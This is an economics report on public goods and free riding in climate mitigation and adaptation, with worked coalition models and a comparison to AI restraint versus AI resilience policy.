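# Local adaptation and global mitigation as public goods in climate and AI

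## Public goods, free riding and the terms of the comparison

When one country cuts its carbon dioxide emissions, warming slows slightly for every country, whereas a sea wall protects the coast behind it. Much of the economics of climate cooperation rests on that difference. Cutting emissions is a global public good, which each country has reason to leave to others, while preparing for a warmer climate is largely a local good, which countries have reason to provide for themselves. Governments and companies have a similar pair of options for reducing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They can limit which AI systems exist and who can use them, or they can prepare hospitals, banks and elections for the systems already in use. Checking whether the incentives divide the same way in both fields requires a few terms from economics, because "public" and "local" each have more than one meaning.

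### Four kinds of good

A good is *rival* if one party's use of it leaves less for others. It is *excludable* if the supplier can shut out those who do not pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives international examples of the four combinations of these properties. A cross-border oil reserve is both rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. Ocean fish are rival, since a boat that lands a tuna leaves one fewer for the next boat, but nobody can easily fence off the sea, so they are a common good, or common-pool resource. A satellite network can serve one more country at no loss to the rest, but its operator can refuse to serve a country, so it is a club good. A stable climate is neither rival nor excludable, which makes it a public good.

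Paul Samuelson usually gets the credit for bringing the theory into modern economics, in a 1954 paper. His definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes it, covers only rivalry, requiring that everyone enjoy the good in common and that no one's consumption subtract from anyone else's. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the two-part definition in today's textbooks to Richard Musgrave in 1969, and the two-by-two table to a 1973 textbook by Musgrave and Musgrave.

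The two properties do different work, so it helps to keep them apart. Because a public good is non-rival, supplying it to one more beneficiary costs nothing, and there is no point in withholding it. Because it is non-excludable, nobody has to pay to get it. Excludability can also change while the good itself stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes exclusion as a problem of technology and gives television as an example: a station that broadcasts over the air cannot pick its viewers, and a cable company can. A public good that becomes excludable turns into a club good, as a reference entry on FindLaw defines the term, and then outsiders have a reason to join and pay. (The same entry adds a limit: new members lower the average cost, but past some point they crowd each other, and the good starts to become rival.)

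### Free riding

A free rider enjoys a good that others provide, but contributes less than it would if everyone had to contribute. One party's contribution will not make an inadequate supply adequate, and if the supply is already adequate, the party can enjoy the good without contributing. Either way, it keeps what it would have contributed. If every party reasons like this, nobody provides the good.

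The idea of free riding is much older than the theory of public goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand never could, because each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Desmarais-Tremblay identifies a footnote that Musgrave published in 1939 as the first clear statement of the argument in English. Musgrave borrowed the word "pathological" for free riding. He did not think people were purely selfish, and supposed only for the sake of argument that everyone would act that way. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) later generalised the argument to all kinds of collective action.

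That reservation has held up. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, start from the observation that people free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. So "prone to free riding" describes an incentive to hold back, which some parties will not act on.

### How far the benefits reach

A public good is always public to a particular group. National defence covers a country, and clean air covers the people who live in the area. Blomquist and colleagues note that a good can be public within a community, a city, a country or a region. How widely a good is shared matters most for comparing climate with AI.

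Measures against flooding range from private goods to global public goods. Putting a house on stilts is a private good because it keeps only the people in that house dry. A town's sea wall protects every household behind it, including those that would rather not pay. A national flood forecast serves a whole country, and flood control upstream on a shared river protects a region of several countries. Avoided emissions benefit the whole world, lowering flood risk by slowing sea level rise. A *local public good* is a public good whose benefits stay within a town, country or region.

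The reach of a public good matters because it affects whether all the beneficiaries fall under one authority that can make them pay. Every household behind a town's wall would prefer that the neighbours paid for it, but the town council can tax them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when citizens vote on whether everybody pays, nobody can free ride on the result, and the problem becomes one of agreeing on what to build. No global government can impose contributions on states in this way. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that applied the theory of global public goods to AI, gives this as the reason why the world supplies emissions cuts and disease eradication only in part or not at all. Distance as such does not matter, so a wall that protects two towns on either side of a border may be harder to fund than a much longer one inside a single country.

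The benefits and harms of an action often reach people other than the one who acts, and economists call these effects *spillovers*. Woodruff, in *Adaptation*, compares a coastal homeowner who raises the house with one who builds a sea wall in front of it. Raising the house helps the owner, while the wall may also protect neighbours who paid nothing, or push water onto their land. Woodruff concludes that most adaptation falls somewhere between a private and a public good. Calling adaptation simply "local" can therefore obscure its effects on others.

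### How contributions add up

Two goods can both reach the whole world and still give countries quite different reasons to contribute, because the supply of a good is not always the sum of the contributions to it. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer set out three ways contributions can combine, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the walls of a city. If the city's safety depends on the strength of one wall, and that strength depends on the combined work of all the builders, safety is a *total-effort* good. If each builder is responsible for a stretch of the wall and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, safety is a *weakest-link* good. If there are several walls, one behind the other, and only the highest matters, safety is a *best-shot* good. For contributions x₁ to xₙ, supply is their sum, minimum or maximum, respectively.

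The table shows the supply under each rule when five countries contribute 10, 8, 8, 6 and 1, and how that supply changes if only the smallest or only the largest contributor changes its contribution.

| | Total-effort | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 33 | 1 | 10 |
| Smallest contributor adds 1 | 34 | 2 | 10 |
| Largest contributor adds 1 | 34 | 1 | 11 |
| Smallest contributor stops | 32 | 0 | 10 |
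| Largest contributor stops | 23 | 0 | 8 |

With a total-effort good, an extra unit does the same amount of good whoever supplies it, so nobody is specially placed to act. The good is undersupplied because each country weighs the full cost of its unit against only its own share of the benefit. In Varian's two-party model, the party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other does none. Small contributors hardly matter. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the example of Monaco and Montenegro, which could stay out of every climate agreement without much effect on the climate.

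Only the smallest contributor can raise the supply of a weakest-link good by giving more. In the example, 28 of the 33 units add nothing to supply. The country that gives 1 can double supply by giving 2. The other four have no reason to give more, but they do have a reason to help that country do so. If the same 33 units were spread evenly, at 6.6 each, supply would rise from 1 to 6.6 with no increase in total spending, assuming that a unit costs the same everywhere. Polio eradication is a weakest-link good because the virus has to disappear from every country.

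Free riding in the ordinary sense is hard with a weakest-link good, because a country that contributes less than everyone else reduces its own supply too. In Varian's model, identical parties who act separately can reach the level that is best for the whole group, however many they are. But many lower levels are also stable. If each country expects the others to give 1, it makes sense for it to give 1 too, so the parties need confidence in one another to reach the best level. Real parties also differ, and a larger group is likely to have a worse weakest member, which makes the good less secure.

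With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, so the other four countries could stop giving and supply would stay at 10. A country that gives 8 would have to add 3 units to raise supply by 1, while the country that gives 10 would have to add only 1. Defence against asteroids is the usual example, because one country that can deflect an asteroid protects everybody.

Best-shot goods also show that free riding and undersupply are different things. Theory predicts the most free riding for best-shot goods and the least for weakest-link goods, and Harrison and Hirshleifer report that their experiments, in which the players moved in sequence, strongly confirmed this. Yet a best-shot good can be well supplied even if four out of five countries do nothing. AI Impacts expects asteroid defence to be provided because at least one country probably has both the means and a sufficient interest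 of its own. Anomaly is less confident, because a capable country may still hold out in the hope that another will act first. The disagreement seems to depend on how many countries are capable, since waiting makes no sense for a country that is the only capable one but might make sense if there are three or four.

These three rules are pure cases. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studies the goods in between. "Weaker link" goods lie between the weakest link and the plain sum, and "better shot" goods lie between the best shot and the plain sum. A network of laboratories that monitor for new diseases is plausibly a weaker-link good, because a gap in one country hurts everyone but the rest of the network can still detect some of them.

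Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) applied the same threefold division to international affairs, calling the categories aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. It added two more categories, one for standards that countries need to share and one for *mutual restraint*, meaning goods that countries supply by not doing something. Bans on nuclear testing belong under mutual restraint, and AI Impacts placed there the problem of stopping governments from building a superhuman AI that serves only themselves. This category describes what countries are supposed to do, but not how their restraint combines. Emissions cuts are restraint of a kind, and they combine by addition, so a country that fails to make them does damage in proportion to its emissions. The taboo on using nuclear weapons is also restraint, but a single use might end it.

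A public good's reach is also independent of how contributions to it add up. A town's sea wall is local and close to a weakest-link good, since the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Asteroid defence is global and best-shot. Predicting whether countries will supply a global good therefore also requires knowing how their contributions add up.

### Mitigation and adaptation, restraint and resilience

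In climate policy, *mitigation* means limiting climate change by cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air, for example by replacing a coal plant with a solar farm. *Adaptation* means adjusting to climate change so that a given amount of it does less harm, for example by building sea walls, planting drought-resistant crops or setting up heat-warning systems.

The AI counterparts come from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which describes harm from AI as the result of a five-step chain: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. "Capability-modifying" interventions act on the first two steps. For example, a company might decline to build a system with a certain dangerous skill, release it in stages, or offer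 it only through an interface the company controls. Adaptation acts on the last three steps and, in the paper's definition, holds fixed which capabilities exist and how they spread.

Their running example is phishing, in which a criminal uses a language model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to get into its systems. A developer that cuts off customers who use its model this way is modifying a capability. A company that trains its staff to spot such emails, or gives very few employees access to its most sensitive files, is adapting, because it reduces the damage while the criminal still has the model.

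*AI restraint* means limiting which AI capabilities are developed or released, or how fast and how widely they spread. It covers most of what Bernardi and colleagues call capability modification. Their term also includes changes that leave a system as capable and as available as before, such as making its output easier to recognise as machine-made.

In this report, *AI resilience* means measures that reduce the harm from AI capabilities that already exist, together with a society's capacity to take such measures. Bernardi and colleagues call the measures adaptation and use "resilience" only for the capacity to adapt, meaning a society's ability to repeatedly identify risks from AI, work out possible responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. In their terms, staff training against phishing is adaptation, and a public body that notices a new kind of attack early and knows whom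 to warn is part of resilience. Their narrower sense is still useful because a country can buy a particular defence from abroad much more easily than it can buy the capacity to notice that it needs one.

In their paper's first footnote, Bernardi and colleagues call the distinction in climate policy between mitigation and adaptation analogous to their own. Mitigation deals with a risk at its source, as capability modification does, while adaptation reduces the impact of the climate change that happens anyway. They also cite an estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

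The parallel in the footnote concerns where in a chain of causes an intervention acts. The footnote does not address who pays for the intervention or who benefits, and two interventions can act at the same point in their respective chains but spread their benefits quite differently. The paper's main argument for adaptation is also about feasibility. As the cost of training a given capability falls, more actors can afford it, and controls at the source become harder to apply. That could be true whether or not restraint is a public good.

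Several international statements call AI safety a global public good, but that label is very little help in predicting what any one country will do, because it covers all three rules. Blomquist and colleagues examine those statements and find parts of AI safety that fit each rule. They suggest that common standards for assessing systems depend on broad joint effort, that basic monitoring is only as good as it is in the least careful jurisdiction, and that a breakthrough in proving software correct could come from one place and serve everyone.

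The analogy with climate therefore rests on two claims. The first is that AI restraint is a global public good prone to free riding. This requires that one country's restraint benefit other countries, including those that exercise none, and that each country gain by leaving the restraint to others. Restraint must also be a *good*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, something is not a collective good for a group that loses more by providing it than it gains. Anomaly makes a related criticism of Barrett for treating bans on cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods when it is unclear that people everywhere want such bans. A government that expects to gain more from fast AI development than it fears to lose disagrees about whether restraint is worth having, so it is not free riding when it declines to hold back.

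The second claim is that AI resilience is a local good that states will supply, but states may not supply it even if it is local. If the benefits of a defence stay inside a country, its government can tax the people who benefit and no longer has the usual excuse to wait for other countries. It may still lack the money or the skill, or it may not see the danger in time. The claim about resilience and the earlier one about restraint can also fail separately. Resilience could spill over borders even if restraint is a global public good, and it could be local even if a few leading countries have reason to supply restraint on their own.

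## Why emissions cuts are undersupplied

Emissions cuts add up across countries, but the total is too small. Economists usually explain this shortfall with a model simple enough to work through by hand. The model also predicts that voluntary treaties will hardly help, which is a stronger and more doubtful claim.

### Ten countries without a treaty

Suppose N identical countries each choose how much to *abate*, meaning how far to cut emissions below the level they would otherwise reach. Every unit abated anywhere is worth b to each country. Abating q units costs a country cq²/2, so each unit costs more than the last. If Q is the world total, each country's payoff is bQ − cq²/2.

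A country acting alone cuts emissions until the next unit costs as much as the country gains from it, which is b. After q units, the next one costs about cq, so the country stops at q = b/c. That last unit is also worth b to each of the other N − 1 countries, but the country doesn't count their gain. If the countries chose together, each would cut until the next unit cost as much as it was worth to all of them, Nb, and so would abate Nb/c.

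With ten countries and b = c = 1, each country acting alone abates 1 unit, for a world total of 10. The joint optimum is 10 units each, or 100 in total. Each country's payoff would be 50 at the optimum (100 in benefits less 50 in costs), compared with 9.5 when everyone acts alone. But each country would gain by cutting less while the others kept to the optimum. If the other nine abate 10 units each, a country that drops from 10 units to 1 loses 9 in benefits but saves 49.5 in costs, which raises its payoff to 90.5.

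In this model, a free-riding country still makes the emissions cuts whose domestic benefits cover their cost, but it makes no others. Its choice doesn't depend on what other countries do, because another unit of abatement is worth 1 to it whether the others have abated 9 units or 90. (If extra abatement were worth less as the total rose, a country would cut less when others cut more.) Both points matter for the dispute over whether free riding explains climate policy.

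### Why voluntary treaties stay small

Since no world government can hold states to a climate treaty, economists look for treaties that are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. They took this test from research on price-fixing cartels, where a firm can also do better by staying out while the others restrict output. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, and Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) applied it to environmental agreements.

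In the standard version, countries first decide whether to join. The k members then choose the cuts that maximise their joint payoff, while each outsider acts alone. A unit of abatement is worth kb to the members together, so each member abates kb/c, while each outsider still abates b/c. The ten-country numbers give these results:

| Treaty members | Cut by each member | World total | Payoff of each member | Payoff of a member that leaves |
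|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

A member that leaves the treaty saves (k² − 1)/2, because its own cuts drop from k units to 1. It also loses some climate protection. Its own abatement falls by k − 1, and each of the k − 1 remaining members abates one unit less because they no longer take the leaver's benefit into account, so the total loss is 2(k − 1). Dividing both amounts by k − 1 shows that leaving pays when (k + 1)/2 is greater than 2, or when k is greater than 3.

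The largest stable treaty therefore has three members. They abate 9 units between them and the seven outsiders add 7, for a total of 16 out of a possible 100. Each outsider gets a payoff of 15.5 and each member gets 11.5, so every country would prefer that others form the treaty while it stays out.

The limit of three holds for any number of countries and any values of b and c, which cancel out of the comparison. If 190 countries share the climate, a treaty of three raises total abatement from 190 to 196, while the optimum is 36,100. Barrett likewise concluded that treaties can do little to improve on uncoordinated behaviour when many countries share a resource. The limit varies slightly with the model. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and reports that treaties typically have two or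 three members, with at most four in a common version where benefits and costs are both quadratic.

### What the limit of three depends on

Real environmental treaties are much larger than the model predicts. Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that they have 25 members on average and that more than three quarters of them include more than five countries. Either these treaties achieve very little or the model leaves out something that holds them together, and economists have explored several possibilities for what that might be.

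A modest treaty can achieve more than an ambitious one because more countries will stay in it. The model's treaty always demands the cuts that are best for its members as a group, so it becomes more demanding as it grows. If a treaty asks for only half as much, six countries in the ten-country example can form a stable treaty in which each abates 3 units. The world total rises to 22 units, and each member gets 17.5, compared with 11.5 in the treaty of three.

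The limit also depends on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. A member that leaves the ten-country treaty gets 81.5 only if the other nine keep the treaty going. If it expected the treaty to collapse, it would expect 9.5 and would stay. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens showed in the 1990s how the expectation of collapse can sustain a treaty that includes every country. But the nine remaining members would get 41.5 each by keeping the treaty and 9.5 by abandoning it, so it is hard to see why they would abandon it.

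Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) took a middle position, in which a country considering leaving works out who else would leave next. In the ten-country example, this makes a treaty of five stable. If one member left, another would follow, and the first leaver would end up outside a treaty of three with a payoff of 15.5, down from 17.5. A treaty of eight is stable by the same reasoning, and it raises total abatement to 66. The costs and benefits of abatement are the same in all these cases, so the rise in abatement from 16 to 66 comes entirely from what governments believe about one another.

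In many repeated games, players cooperate because they fear later punishment. Barrett's second model in the 1994 paper repeats the game forever but allows only punishments that the other countries would not want to call off by renegotiating, and treaties still achieve little when many countries are involved. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a simpler game, in which each country either cooperates or doesn't, and finds that the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three to at least 200.

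Harstad adds investment in clean technology to a model that runs over many periods. If a treaty can fix both emissions and investment, the limit is still three members, however patient the countries are, because patience raises the value of free riding as well as the value of staying in. Surprisingly, more countries may join when the treaty fixes only emissions and leaves investment to each country, as climate negotiations mostly have. A country that has built many wind farms can expect the next treaty to require deeper cuts, so countries build less when a treaty is about to expire. If a country stays out, the others may sign for only one period and wait for it to return. Everyone invests too little in the meantime, which hurts the absent country too and gives it a reason to join in the first place.

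The size of the treaty this threat can hold together depends on how steeply the cost of clean technology rises compared with the cost of using less energy. If countries value the next period at 90% of the current one, Harstad's formulas allow a stable treaty of up to 21 countries when the two costs rise equally steeply, but of at most four when the cost of technology rises twice as steeply. The effect disappears if the length of the treaty is fixed in advance. Small treaties also remain possible in every case, so Harstad has shown that a large treaty can be stable but not that one will form.

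Differences between countries also matter, mainly because they allow for side payments. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations* (Singer and Musacchio, 2010) studies the removal of dead satellites from orbit, which has the same structure as cutting emissions because each nation pays to remove its own satellites and everyone who uses the orbit benefits. The model has twelve nations with very different launch rates, and treaty members can compensate one another using McGinty's (2007) method. The best stable treaty had six members, the three largest launchers and the three smallest, and achieved 46% of the clean-up that would be best for all twelve. Without a treaty, the same formulas give about 19%.

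Inequality between countries can by itself produce large treaties that do little to reduce emissions. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large coalitions were stable only if they included countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer relatively little from pollution. Such countries have little reason to make large cuts, so their membership adds little to the total reduction.

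Treaties may also become harder to sustain as the planet warms. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation*, simulated unequal regions whose emissions raise the temperature over time. The gap between what members and outsiders chose to emit widened as it got hotter, so staying out became more attractive and the stable coalition shrank. Advanced regions stayed in throughout, while emerging and developing regions came and went. One might hope that the threat of a tipping point, an abrupt and damaging shift in the climate, would pull countries together. In the simulations it gave each region a reason to cut emissions but a stronger reason to free ride, and total emissions went up. (Rewards for members or penalties on outsiders, such as tariffs, could enlarge the coalition.)

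### Whether free riding explains climate policy

None of these variations tests whether governments behave like the countries in the model. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that the evidence that they do is weak. They take the theory of free riding to predict that countries will do more when others do more and less when others do less, and that they will do nothing unless a treaty restrains free riders. Their review of climate policies supports neither prediction. Governments have acted regardless of what other countries did, both with and without a treaty.

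Some countries have acted on emissions without waiting for all the others to join. Finland, Norway and Sweden all taxed carbon by 1991, before the United Nations had a climate convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emissions targets, but other countries brought it into force four years later.

Aklin and Mildenberger think that conflict within countries explains this record better. A carbon tax hurts coal miners, steelmakers and people who drive long distances, but helps firms that sell wind turbines. Climate policy then depends on which side has more political power. A government that does little may be protecting its coal industry without considering other countries' emissions.

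Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of collective action imply neither of the two predictions, so testing the predictions can't show how well those models explain climate politics. The ten-country example supports their argument. Each country there abates 1 unit without any treaty, so we should expect some early carbon taxes. Each also abates 1 unit whatever the others do, so the example involves no reciprocity.

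Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) held to their position in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. They have a point about the burden of proof. Kennard and Schnakenberg rebut one argument against the free-riding model, but in doing so they show how many patterns of behaviour are consistent with it. Aklin and Mildenberger had already argued in 2020 that free riding and domestic conflict often predict the same observable behaviour. Both accounts predict too little abatement, so observing it is not evidence for one over the other.

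The free-riding and domestic-conflict accounts differ on what a government would do if it faced no domestic opposition, such as a coal lobby. If free riding is the obstacle, the government would still make only the cuts that benefit its own country on balance, whereas it would go further if domestic conflict is the only obstacle. No government has ever been in that position, so the debate relies on indirect evidence.

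Some of that evidence favours domestic conflict as the explanation. The United States joined the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, under Barack Obama in 2016. It left under Donald Trump in 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in 2021 and left again under Trump in 2026. Neither climate damage to the United States nor other countries' efforts to cut emissions rose and fell with those changes.

Survey experiments give a more mixed picture. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger report three experiments, run in ten countries with large emissions, on how people respond to foreign governments' climate pledges. Unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious policy, but pledges that depended on what other countries did had no such effect. The public therefore seems to show a kind of reciprocity, but it doesn't respond to the "we will if you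 will" offer, which is the obvious remedy for free riding. It is unclear how far these results carry over from public opinion to policy.

Action abroad can also lower c by making cuts easier at home, an effect the simple model leaves out. Countries that bought solar panels early helped bring down the price for everyone else, and a carbon tax that does no visible harm to one economy may reassure voters in another.

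Domestic conflict and free riding probably explain different parts of the problem. Domestic conflict affects which costs and benefits a government counts, and so how much it cuts emissions for its own country's sake. Free riding explains why even a government that counts all the benefits to its own country would still ignore the benefits to other countries.

### What a tonne of carbon costs the country that emits it

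A country's *domestic cost of carbon* is the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide causes inside that country, and the *social cost of carbon* is the damage that the same tonne causes worldwide. They correspond to b and Nb in the model. A self-interested country will cut emissions a lot without any treaty if its domestic cost is large, but will do next to nothing if it is tiny.

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, argue that the largest economies benefit substantially from their own emissions cuts. They estimate that one degree Celsius of warming lowers world economic output by 12%, roughly six times as much as earlier research suggested. This puts the social cost of carbon above $1,000 a tonne. The United States, with about a fifth of the world economy, would bear a little over $200 of that. The cuts brought about by US clean-energy subsidies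 cost around $80 a tonne, so by their estimate those cuts save the United States more than they cost, even counting only damage to America. On older estimates, the social cost is around $150 a tonne and the American share is about $30, so the same cuts cost the country more than they save it.

The difference comes from how Bilal and Känzig measured temperature. Earlier studies mostly compared countries to see whether a country's economy does worse in years when that country is unusually hot. Such comparisons miss anything that affects all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig used the global average temperature, which tracks extreme weather more closely than a single country's temperature does.

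Their method also makes the result easy to dispute. It relies on a single global temperature record with a limited number of sharp swings since 1960, many of them due to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. If an oil crisis coincided with a hot year, a statistical model could attribute its effects to heat. Extrapolating from brief warm spells to permanent warming is also a problem. It could overstate the harm, because people can prepare for permanent warming, or understate it, because some damage builds up slowly. The estimate is a reason to take large domestic costs seriously, but probably not to treat $200 as settled.

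Even if Bilal and Känzig are right, the world still gets too few cuts. In round figures, a tonne of emissions would then do $1,000 of damage worldwide and $200 in the United States. The United States gains from every cut that costs less than $200 a tonne, but it has no reason of its own to make one that costs $500, even though that cut would save the world twice its cost. A country that bears 1% of the damage would stop at $10. Doubling the damage everywhere would double both the cuts each country makes alone and the cuts it ought to make, so each would still make the same fraction of the cuts it should. In the ten-country model, that fraction is a tenth.

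The fraction of the optimum that countries achieve depends on how concentrated the damage is. If five equal economies bore all of it, each acting alone would make a fifth of its optimal cut. Under the largest stable treaty, which would still have three members, total cuts would reach 11 units out of an optimal 25, or 44%, compared with 16% for ten countries. A few large economies can therefore get much closer to the optimum by themselves than a three-member treaty could in a world of 190 equal countries.

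### The Paris Agreement in late 2026

The Paris Agreement sets a common temperature goal and lets each country decide what to contribute towards it. Cai and colleagues note that this flexibility brings in almost every country but makes the agreement hard to enforce.

As of October 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement. Its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, and in the same month the Trump administration announced that it would also leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests. The remaining countries' pledges fall far short of the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries carried out their pledges in full, and by 2.8°C under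 the policies then in place.

The Paris Agreement can have nearly 200 members, even though the theory allows only three, because it requires less of them. In the model, each of the three countries commits to cutting emissions by three times as much as it would alone. A member of the Paris Agreement can pledge only what it would have done anyway, so under the theory it has no reason to stay out.

It is hard to tell how many of the pledges go beyond what countries would have done for their own sake. A pledge to emit less than today may require no effort if emissions are already falling, so *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* measures each country's pledge against a projection of its emissions made at the time of the pledge. This shows how much a country has promised to change course, but not whether it would have done so for its own sake. Without knowing that, one can't tell whether the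 agreement has reduced free riding.

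## Who benefits from climate adaptation and who pays for it

If adaptation is largely a local good, it should need much less international cooperation than mitigation does. The textbook argument for this has two premises:

1. The party that adapts receives the benefit.
2. A party that receives the benefit of a worthwhile measure has reason to pay for it, and so will pay.

If both are true, countries will adapt without a treaty.

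Most towns and countries can hardly change how much the planet warms, but they can change how badly the warming hurts them. Suppose a country can prevent 100 of damage by spending 40. If it spends the money on a sea wall, it gets back the full 100, so it builds the wall. If it spends the money on cutting emissions, and the damage would have fallen equally on ten countries, it gets back only 10 and has no reason to go ahead.

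### Private and joint adaptation

In *Efficient Adaptation to Climate Change* (2000), Mendelsohn distinguishes *private adaptation*, which people and firms undertake for themselves, from *joint adaptation*, whose benefits many people share. He expects a lot of private adaptation in farming, energy, timber and recreation, because it is in people's own interest. But he expects individuals to provide too little joint adaptation, such as sea walls, water control and ecosystem management, so governments have to provide it.

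Mendelsohn (2012) reasons that adaptation is worth having only if its benefit exceeds its cost. People who adapt privately bear the cost and get the benefit, so they will usually do about the right amount. Markets can't achieve this for a measure that helps many people at once, because they have no way to coordinate payments from all of them. Suppose a wall costs $10 million and saves each of 1,000 households $20,000. It is worth twice what it costs, but no household would spend $10 million to save $20,000. A city council can build it by charging each household $10,000.

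Mendelsohn allows for exceptions in which private adaptation also affects other people. A farmer who responds to drought by pumping more groundwater leaves less for the neighbours, because an aquifer is a common-pool resource, and droughts make the problem worse. A family that buys an air conditioner gets all the cooling but may add to emissions that affect everyone.

Joint adaptation can also go wrong. The taxes that pay for a wall may discourage people from working or investing, so the wall has to be worth somewhat more than its price. A government may defend land that people would do better to leave. Mendelsohn advises governments to deal with climate problems as they arise. This guards against building too early, but a wall that takes twenty years to plan and build may then be finished too late.

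Mendelsohn's distinction separates what markets can do from what needs a government, so it applies within a single country. A sea wall is joint adaptation for the households behind it, but if they all live in the same country, that country gets the whole benefit. The first premise is then true of the country, though false of every household, unless the effects cross a national border.

### Six measures and their effects abroad

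Some adaptation measures have almost no effect abroad, while others have most of their effect there.

| Measure | Who gains | Who loses | Who can be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer switches to a crop that needs less water | The farmer | Almost nobody | Everyone else, because the farmer owns the harvest |
| A city builds a sea wall | Everyone behind the wall | Possibly neighbours along the coast | Nobody behind the wall |
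| A country dams a river that flows into the next country | Water users upstream, and sometimes people downstream who suffer fewer floods | People downstream, if they get less water | The downstream country, from the stored water but not from the flood protection |
| A country bans food exports after a bad harvest | Its own food buyers | Its own farmers and foreign buyers | Foreign buyers |
| Weather services collect and share observations | Anyone who gets a better forecast | Almost nobody | Anyone, if a service keeps its data to itself |
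| Scientists breed heat-tolerant crops | Farmers in similar climates, and people who buy their food | Possibly farmers who compete with them | Farmers who can't pay, if the breeder holds a patent |

The farmer and the city fit the textbook argument. The farmer can adapt without government help, except perhaps advice on what to plant. The city needs the power to tax but doesn't need help from other countries. New York, for example, announced a $20 billion adaptation plan in 2013, the year after Hurricane Sandy flooded it.

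A dam can harm or help the country downstream, and the two cases call for opposite remedies. Suppose a dam costs 40 and is worth 60 to the country that builds it, but does 30 of damage downstream by holding back water in dry months. The upstream country gains 20 and builds it, although the two countries together lose 10, so there is too much adaptation. Now suppose the dam still costs 40 and is worth only 35 upstream, but saves the downstream country 30 by preventing floods. The upstream country would lose 5 and doesn't build it, although the two countries together would gain 25. The result is too little adaptation, which resembles free riding in a way the first case does not.

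Either problem can be solved if one country pays the other. Under the Columbia River Treaty of 1961, for instance, the United States paid Canada for dams that reduced flooding on the American side. Only two governments had to agree, and each knew what it would gain. Countries may find it harder to agree on payments when a dam harms the other country, because they first have to settle who has a right to the water.

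An export ban protects a country's food buyers partly by moving the shortage abroad. Suppose a country normally grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. Bad weather cuts the harvest to 90, leaving 20 for export if people eat as usual. If the government bans exports, foreign buyers lose 30 tonnes although the weather destroyed only 10. World prices rise, which gives other exporting countries a reason to ban exports too. Russia banned grain exports in 2010 after heat and drought ruined much of its crop. Each ban may make sense for the country that imposes it, so an agreement would have to discourage this kind of adaptation.

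Weather forecasting has mostly beneficial effects on other countries. Weather moves across borders, so a forecast for one country depends on observations from many others, and a region with few weather stations makes forecasts worse elsewhere too. A rich country may therefore gain by paying for stations in a poor one. National weather services already exchange observations through the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency. Warning people is still a local task, and a good cyclone forecast won't save a fishing village unless somebody does it.

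Research on heat-tolerant crops can benefit many countries. Once scientists have bred a wheat variety that survives hotter summers, farmers can grow it anywhere with similar conditions. This makes the research close to a best-shot good, although breeders usually have to adjust a variety to local soils and pests. Rich countries that grow wheat have reason to pay for wheat research, but much less reason to pay for research on cassava or millet, which matter most to farmers in poor countries. A patent can attract private money by turning a new variety into a club good, but it also shuts out farmers who can't afford the seed.

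### Whether adaptation is a global public good

Some researchers think these cross-border effects are common enough to change how we should classify adaptation as a whole. Benzie and Persson (2019), in *Governing borderless climate risks*, criticise what they call the territorial framing of adaptation, in which each country deals with the climate risks on its own territory. They point out that risks also cross borders with goods, capital and people. In 2011, for example, floods in Thailand stopped factories that made a large share of the world's hard drives, and computer makers on other continents ran short. Better flood defences around those factories would have helped foreign firms that had never paid Thai taxes.

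Khan and Munira go further in *Climate change adaptation as a global public good* (2021). They describe adaptation as an afterthought in the 1992 climate convention. It has since become more urgent because countries have done too little to cut emissions and extreme weather, including events whose effects cross borders, has become more frequent. They note that the Paris Agreement therefore treats adaptation as a global goal and responsibility, but that rich countries still provide very little money for it.

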